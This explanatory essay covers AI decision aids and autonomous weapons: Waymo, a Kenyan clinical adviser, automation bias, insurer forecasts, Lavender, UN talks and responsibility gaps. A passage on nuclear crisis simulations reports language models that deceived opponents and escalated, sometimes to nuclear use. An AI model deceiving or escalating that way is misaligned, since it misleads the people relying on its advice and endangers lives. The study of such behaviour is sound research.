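Nobody yet knows how much Waymo's cars reduce deaths. The US has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. The company also gives no separate figure for fatal crashes.

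A low injury rate can also hide a specific defect. Thousands of Waymos run the same software, so a fault like driving past stopped school buses isn't limited to one driver. Waymo recalled its cars over this fault in December 2025 and changed the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 the federal safety regulator began examining whether the change worked, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Software has the advantage over human drivers that one repair can reach every car, but somebody still has to check that the repair works.

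### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

In medicine, the case for machines began with simple formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical and expert prediction, and the statistics did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Those results mostly concern forecasts from facts already collected, but a clinician examining a feverish child also has to work out which facts to collect.

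Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It checks the notes clinicians type during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI was Penda's partner in the study, so both were evaluating their own work.

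A newer trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2025 study, randomly assigned clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to use the record system with or without the adviser. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, under 52 clinicians with the tool and 51 without. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports failures in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. That is only about 200 failures, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

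Documentation and treatment planning improved. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is accurate but easy to misread as a claim about patients' health.

Decisions could improve without patients doing better because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and some mistakes take much longer than 14 days to show. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the baby home, he might well have looked fine two weeks later. So the result doesn't show that the tool is useless, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o. But an argument about saving lives has to rest on evidence about patients, and the best evidence from these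 clinics so far shows no benefit to them.

Both studies also tested advice, with the clinician making every decision. They measured how a machine and a person did together, so they don't show how the machine would have done alone. This combination also has its own problems.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should make them doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

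Even a diligent doctor can develop this bias. Suppose a program misreads 1 scan in 100 and a proper check takes three minutes. A radiologist who checks every scan spends five hours for each mistake she catches. After a few weeks she checks a little less carefully, and nothing goes wrong because the program was right about those scans. She gets no sign that her attention has slipped until after she has missed a mistake. A more accurate program makes the bias worse, since it gives her even less reason to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer more as a machine's answer gets harder to check.

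The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 colleagues, as *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The experimenters had in fact written the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

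| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. But the experiment compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with none. A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The harm per bad suggestion was smaller in this experiment, and a tool that is usually right would still help on balance.

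Warnings seem to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, those warned that the AI could make mistakes adopted less of its bias. Explanations are less reliable. The review of medical education reports that showing a machine's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more. This complicates Moor's idea of judging machines by their justifications when nobody can simply mark their answers right or wrong.

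People may also lose the skill they need to check a machine's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

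The study compares two periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed between them, or the doctors may have been busier in one. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and perhaps the doctors had only got used to a screen that showed them where to look. Lost skill and reliance on the screen would both be a problem for a hospital that counts on its doctors to take over when the system fails.

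### When overriding makes things worse

Say a machine gets a share $m$ of its decisions right. A person reviews each one, wrongly overrides a share $a$ of the right answers, and corrects a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Together they get

$$m(1-a) + (1-m)b$$

of the decisions right. This beats the machine alone only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Take 1,000 patients, a machine that is right about 900 of them, and a doctor who would be right about 800 on her own. The figures are invented:

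| Who decides | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | – | – | 800 |
| Machine alone | – | – | 900 |
| Doctor who overrides freely ($a$ = 6%, $b$ = 40%) | 54 | 40 | 886 |
| Doctor who overrides carefully ($a$ = 2%, $b$ = 40%) | 18 | 40 | 922 |
| Doctor who has stopped looking closely ($a$ = 1%, $b$ = 10%) | 9 | 10 | 901 |

The doctor who overrides freely catches 40 of the machine's 100 mistakes, and she will probably remember them. She still makes the results worse overall, because the machine is right nine times as often as it is wrong, and she overturns more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. Automation bias produces the last row, where the doctor adds only one correct decision in 1,000.

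Suppose the machine improves but the careful doctor does not. If the machine is right 95% of the time, her review adds one correct decision overall. If it is right 99% of the time, she changes about 20 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 errors, so the patients would be better off without her review. A doctor's override that made sense when the hospital bought the system can become harmful after an upgrade.

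The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. If each error the doctor corrects is a case of meningitis that the machine missed, and each error the doctor introduces keeps someone in hospital for an unnecessary night, then even a doctor who overrides the machine freely is well worth having.

Who overrides the machine also matters. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear infections, using a pretend AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely to accept the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when it was right, followed by the least experienced doctors. The people who most need a machine's help may therefore be the worst at knowing when to reject it.

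On the road, too, a person can undo a machine's correct decision. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an account on the news aggregator HeadTopics, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on because a remote worker had mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

Meehl described the kind of case in which people should override a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. A hospital could ask doctors to name such a fact whenever they override a formula, which would probably prevent many bad overrides and few good ones. Experts tend to think they have such a fact more often than they do, so the hospital would also have to record how the overrides turned out.

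### The wrong goal

Sometimes a more accurate machine wouldn't help, because people have given it the wrong job. In November 2023 the families of two patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

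The nH Predict complaint alleges that patients who appealed a denial won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. The 90% is often quoted as the tool's error rate, though it covers only about 2 of every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. It is still unlikely to be negligible if insurers reverse nearly every denial that patients appeal.

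How the company used the forecast matters more than how accurate it was. Suppose half of the patients like Lokken are ready to go home after 14 days and half after 26. A forecast of 20 days would match the average but be six days off for every patient. That does no harm if a hospital uses the forecast to plan how many beds it needs. But Potter reports that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Staff who met the target would send the slower half home about six days early, even if the patients' doctors disagreed.

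UnitedHealth has said that the program guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. That may be formally true, but a person who risks punishment for disagreeing with a forecast has little power to decide. That risk is enough to explain why such a person follows the forecast, even without automation bias.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims go forward. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, wrote on 29 September 2026 that the company had since had to turn over internal information. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, better predictions would only have helped naviHealth hit the same target more precisely. Judging staff by how many patients got home and stayed out of hospital would have done more good.

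## Machines and the decision to kill

Accuracy matters at least as much in war as in medicine, because a person killed by an army's mistake cannot appeal, as a patient can when an insurer wrongly cuts off her care. Many critics of armed machines would object even to an accurate one. Before considering their objection, it helps to know which parts of military killing are already automated.

### The steps of a strike

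A strike has roughly five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, attacking, and assessing the result. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck near a front line. An analyst works out that it is carrying shells. A commander decides that destroying it is lawful and worth a missile, despite a farmhouse 80 metres away. A crew fires, and somebody studies the pictures to see what happened to the truck and the farmhouse and to judge whether to fire again.

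Machines now do some of the work at every step of an attack. Software searches drone footage for vehicles, suggests what they are, and compares pictures from before and after a strike. Missiles have steered themselves for decades. In a few narrow settings, machines can also decide whether to fire. The Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, judge whether it is a threat, shoot at it and check whether the shots hit. These steps are automated because a crew would have only seconds to carry them out.

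An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The definition depends on who chooses the target, so it excludes some very sophisticated systems and includes some old ones:

| System | Who chooses the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot flies by remote control | The pilot | No |
| Program that recommends targets | The program proposes, a person approves | No |
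| Missile that homes in on a tank its operator has marked | The operator | No |
| Drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives at it | The drone | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun | Yes |

The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has spent years drafting a text on these weapons. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters a person set in advance, such as a drone that a soldier sends to look for tanks and that selects which tank to attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

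Reports conflict on how far armies have used autonomous weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike independently are already in limited use in conflict zones, according to an Associated Press story that WFTV carried in November. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that, as of August, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. Yet ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the same month, calls the weapons "already a reality". Some certainly exist, such as the Phalanx. Their use against people is much harder to establish, because the damage from a drone strike looks the same whether the drone or a pilot chose the target.

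### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that people follow the laws of war poorly, and that a machine wouldn't have to be perfect to do better. He relied partly on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

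A robot feels no anger and has no dead friends to avenge. Arkin thought its lack of fear was even more useful, because a soldier who isn't sure whether the man walking towards him has a bomb may shoot to save himself, while a robot can wait and find out. He also designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each attack before the weapon carries it out. In simplified form, the weapon may fire only if

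$$C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n \wedge (O_1 \vee O_2 \vee \dots \vee O_m).$$

Each $C$ means that the attack does not break a particular prohibition (for example, the target is not a hospital), and each $O$ is an order or rule of engagement that requires an attack. The weapon holds its fire unless every $C$ is true and at least one $O$ applies.

The formula takes its hardest inputs as given. If one condition is "the target is not a civilian", the governor works only as well as whatever decides who is a civilian. In many wars the fighters wear no uniform, and a man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe. A robot can watch him for longer than a frightened soldier would, but watching won't show which he is doing if the two jobs look alike. The governor also enforces whatever constraints its owner enters. Replacing soldiers with robots could prevent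 massacres that angry soldiers commit against orders, but it would also remove a safeguard, because soldiers sometimes refuse to commit a massacre their commander ordered.

Arkin also compares the robot with a soldier on the ground, but the alternative is often a pilot flying a drone from another country. That pilot isn't afraid for his life either, so remote control already provides much of the benefit Arkin wanted, though not when an enemy jams the radio link. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone.

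Arkin could still be right that machines would kill fewer civilians. This is an empirical question, but autonomous weapons have no equivalent of Waymo's millions of miles and published crash reports. Armies have little reason to publish their mistakes, and often nobody counts the dead reliably. In 2013, Arkin supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the legal standards, a more cautious position than people who cite him tend to take.

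### Distinction, proportionality and dignity

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They also forbid an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that both rules need human judgment. The second rule, *proportionality*, is probably harder for a machine to apply, because no common unit measures both a destroyed bridge and three dead children. A program could weigh them only if somebody had given it the weights, and under James Moor's rule that computers must not set priorities among basic values, people would have to choose those weights.

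The best reply is that many attacks don't need much judgment. A warship in the middle of an ocean has no homes near it, and a weapon defending it against a missile doesn't have to recognize a surrender. This is an argument for limiting where and against what people use these weapons, and the Red Cross (ICRC) largely accepts it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, so a weapon that identified it as a target during that time could destroy it after they had left.

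The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful killing, since wounded or surrendering fighters are legally protected too. A man lowering his rifle may be giving up or changing his grip. The ICRC also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. Defenders of the weapons could answer that sensors may one day read such gestures better than a nervous young soldier does, in which case a ban would lead to more deaths. But nobody has evidence for this yet, and testing it would endanger people who are trying to surrender.

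Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, put more weight on dignity. In his view, it is wrong for a person to be killed by a process that can't grasp what a life is, even if the process picked the right person. Someone should at least have considered whether that person had to die.

An artillery shell doesn't understand what a life is either. The gunner may, but gunners routinely fire at map coordinates without considering any particular person there. If dignity requires somebody to think about each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it, and most people who use the argument don't want to go that far. It also seems odd to tell a villager that, for the sake of her dignity, she faces a higher chance of death from a human soldier.

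The argument is stronger when a machine picks out individuals for what they have supposedly done. A convicted burglar might be owed judgment by a person because a sentence condemns him. Killing an enemy conscript in battle doesn't condemn him, since he may have done nothing wrong and his killers can know it. But if a program classifies a man as a member of an armed group based on his phone records, and an army then bombs his house, the classification is much closer to a verdict, and the man never hears the charge against him.

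### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a program in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He relied on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Outsiders can't verify their accounts, and the army denies the central parts.

According to the officers, a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It used signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found it was right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved its lists for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly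 to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Officers also said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and that it often bombed these men at home.

The army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law.

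If the officers are right, how many wrong targets would a brief check leave? With $N$ people marked, a share $e$ of them wrongly, and a review that catches a share $c$ of the errors, the number left is

$$W = N \times e \times (1 - c).$$

Here $N$ is 37,000 and $e$ is 10%, so the review starts with 3,700 people whom the system marked wrongly. Nobody has published a value for $c$. If the reviewer checks only the target's sex, he catches only the women. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people was a woman, $c$ would then be 10%.

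| Share of errors the review catches | Wrongly marked people left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 |
| 10% | 3,330 |
| 50% | 1,850 |
| 90% | 370 |

At 20 seconds each, checking the whole list takes about 206 hours, so ten analysts on ten-hour shifts would finish in just over two days. At half an hour each, which is still a short time to decide whether to kill someone, they would need about six months. An army that wants thousands of targets in a few weeks therefore has a strong reason to keep the check short, even if its rules require independent examination.

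The estimate is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would allow a true error rate from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked as militants. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, and the officers said that definition was vague. The army didn't strike everyone on the list, so these figures count mistaken listings rather than deaths. They also leave out the families and neighbours of the men it did strike, who could be killed even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

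### Would people overrule the machine?

A longer review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in two experiments with more than 500 people in total, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played drone operators. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a strike leaves behind. Participants then saw a quick series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture came back without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

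The robot's opinions were random, but participants still reversed themselves about two thirds of the time when it disagreed. Their initial answers had been right in roughly 70% of cases, so most of those reversals turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the first experiment, having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no difference. In the second, participants trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more.

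The participants were civilians playing a game, and trained soldiers might defer less. They also knew that the robot could be wrong but not that it was guessing, and it isn't foolish to defer when a picture has flashed past too quickly to remember. So the experiment applies best to people who haven't seen the machine's track record, which would include many soldiers using a new system.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make operators worse at their job by removing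 their suspicion of the machine before they have learned how it fails. However, the participants were again members of the public, and comparing people with different backgrounds doesn't prove that training would change any one person in the same way.

### Nuclear crises

A president who believes that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond, so he is even less able to check advice than Abraham's officers were. Researchers have begun to study what language models would advise by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries. The models could choose actions ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear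 weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each game set two models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. On every turn a model could announce one thing and do another, and the models learned to deceive. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in to its opponent, and losing models at most reduced the violence.

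The 95% figure is not a reliable forecast, because twenty-one games between three models is a small sample, and models trained on thousands of thrillers may respond to a fictional crisis by writing another thriller. The study also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared older models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the US and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. This result is more modest than Payne's but in a way more worrying, because people tend to stop checking an adviser that usually sounds like an expert.

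On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement is a political commitment that doesn't define control, provide for inspections or bind Biden's successors. It would also allow a president to approve whatever a model recommended. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, says that the US described human control of autonomous weapons as a topic of talks between Xi and President Trump in November 2026. Discussing control of autonomous weapons does not in itself renew the nuclear pledge.

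### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that a person understands, can stop and answers for each use of force, and does not merely approve it. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. On the officers' account, the man with 20 seconds per target could have stopped a strike, but he didn't understand why Lavender had marked anyone. (Whether he or anybody else could fairly take the blame for a wrong one is a separate difficulty.)

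If "each use of force" means that somebody must consider every target, the requirement rules out the Phalanx, which hardly anyone wants to ban. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS therefore allows people to exercise much of their control in advance. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, so that they could foresee the effects. A commander has a good idea of what he has authorised if a drone may hunt for radars over ten square kilometres of open sea for half an hour and attack twice, but very little idea if the same drone spends two days over a city. Under the draft, either people must be able to deactivate the weapon in time or it must disable itself. The weapon also must not significantly change its own mission by learning as it goes, a limit that addresses Norbert Wiener's old worry about the checkers program.

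Governments disagree about how much of this the word "control" should include. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders more discretion. Fully autonomous weapons were among the uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026. Turkey told the experts in September that the text shouldn't require constant direct control at every phase, according to an automatic UN transcript. That seems a correct reading of the draft and sensible for a missile defence system, but it becomes a problem if the limits set in advance are also loose.

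The experts' final report, which they adopted early on 5 September, requires human control and judgment but weakens some of the draft's measures for ensuring them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the weapons. The loss of predictability is probably the most serious, because the draft offered mostly control in advance, which a commander can't exercise over a weapon whose behavior he can't predict.

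### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The report went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members hold a review conference every five years and met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

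About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. Russia delayed the talks the most. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, by contrast, had looked for a compromise.

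Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. This is close to Arkin's argument without his call for a moratorium. Existing law does apply, and nobody at the meeting disputed that. But if each state sets its own definition of control, a state could count a 20-second check as control, and other states would have no agreed text to cite against it.

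The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement does not commit members to binding rules. The expert group may recommend a legal form for the result, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

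There is some reason to doubt that this process will produce a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations at the previous review conference, and the members agreed to "elaborate" possible measures instead. The members have since agreed on a description of the weapons and on the need for human control. Support has also grown. By 2021, 40 countries had called for new law, and in October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly committee's resolution, though voting for a resolution commits a country to less than joining a treaty.

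Countries that want a treaty could leave the convention and write one elsewhere, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt strict rules without Russia's agreement. But the main developers of the weapons might not sign, and South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the talks. Such a treaty could still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, though it would do less to protect people from drones belonging to countries that hadn't joined.

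## Who is to blame when a machine's decision kills

A treaty on autonomous weapons would still have to settle whom to punish when one of them kills the wrong people. We usually blame somebody for a death only if they helped to cause it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it might happen. For example, we blame a surgeon who unknowingly leaves a swab inside a patient, because counting the swabs is part of her job and she should have known.

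Suppose an army's drone keeps learning in the field which vehicles carry ammunition. After a month it treats a tarpaulin as strong evidence of ammunition, because most of the covered trucks it has seen near the front were full of shells. It then destroys a covered bread van and kills the baker.

The programmer wrote the learning rule, but she never saw the tarpaulins and couldn't change what the drone learned after it left her. The commander chose the area and the hours, but he had been told in his briefing that the drone was right 97% of the time, and nobody told him that its behavior had changed since the tests. The soldier using it could have called it back, but his screen showed only the word "ammunition" and he had four seconds to decide.

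People can less easily deny that they helped cause the strike, though the drone's learning weakens that link too. Two hundred engineers worked on the drone, and it would have hit the van even if any one of them had been absent. If drones share what they learn, the lesson about tarpaulins may have come from a unit the commander and the soldier have never heard of.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

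In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gave that name to cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Makers normally pass responsibility to users through a manual, which gives users control of a machine by telling them what it will do. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects candles to do that. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

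His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Its operator often can't either, because the machine works too fast, has better information, or works where no expert is available.
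4. So there are more and more cases in which holding anybody responsible would be unjust.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap. One of his examples is a lift system that learns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker can't remove every such error without stopping the learning. Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

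The second premise is questionable. Many systems stop learning before their makers release them, so the makers can at least test the same version that people will use. The maker of the lifts can also predict that somebody will be stranded, even if he can't predict which executive it will be. Matthias rejects this argument in a footnote, because a statistical fact doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err. But blame doesn't require certainty. A man who fires into a crowd is to blame for hitting someone, even if he had no idea whom he would hit.

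### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the gap to argue that some weapons are wrong to use at all. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't made a mistake. It knows what it is doing and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, we would try him for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead:

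1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. We can't justly blame the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer about the risk, and an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. We can't justly blame the commanding officer, because his orders influenced the machine's choice but didn't determine it.
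4. We can't blame the machine, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and a machine can't suffer in a way that would count as punishment.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that we owe it even to our enemies that someone answers for their deaths. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

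The premises about the officer and the machine seem to conflict, since the machine has to be independent enough to excuse the officer but not independent enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are already in this position. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he is too young to be fully responsible for what he does.

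The comparison is good, but it also suggests a reply to Sparrow. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The court didn't need to show that he controlled each shot the children fired, because putting children into battle was itself the crime.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than people sometimes think. He compares the autonomous weapons of his time to artillery, whose shells may land off target, and says that the officer who orders their use remains responsible. He thinks blame becomes harder to assign as weapons become more autonomous. On this view, a drone that circles until it detects a radar poses no new problem of blame, however dangerous it is.

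### Blaming the decision to deploy

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that the commander lacks the control that responsibility requires. On his fairly demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome happens when he gives it and doesn't happen when he withholds it. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack whatever lawful targets it finds therefore controls whether the people there risk being bombed. He doesn't control whether the drone bombs one particular truck, since in a slightly different situation it might have chosen another truck or none.

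Himmelreich compares him with a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground.

Risks also add up in a way that a commander can foresee. If each mission has a probability $p$ of an unlawful strike, and the missions are independent, then the probability of at least one such strike in $n$ missions is

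$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With an invented risk of 0.5% per mission, a commander who orders 200 missions has about a 63% chance of at least one unlawful strike. He couldn't have predicted the bread van, but he could have predicted something like it. If nobody measured the risk before he sent the drones, he may deserve blame for that too. (Moor's view that people keep a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer is competent fits well here.)

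Sometimes the risk is worth taking. Suppose human crews would have made unlawful strikes on 1% of missions. In that case, a commander who chose the drones did the right thing, and blaming him for the baker's death seems unfair. Himmelreich distinguishes being blameworthy from being answerable. Being answerable means having to explain yourself and perhaps apologize. If a climber and a ranger both die in a mountain rescue, the person who ordered it owes the families an explanation, even if the order was reasonable.

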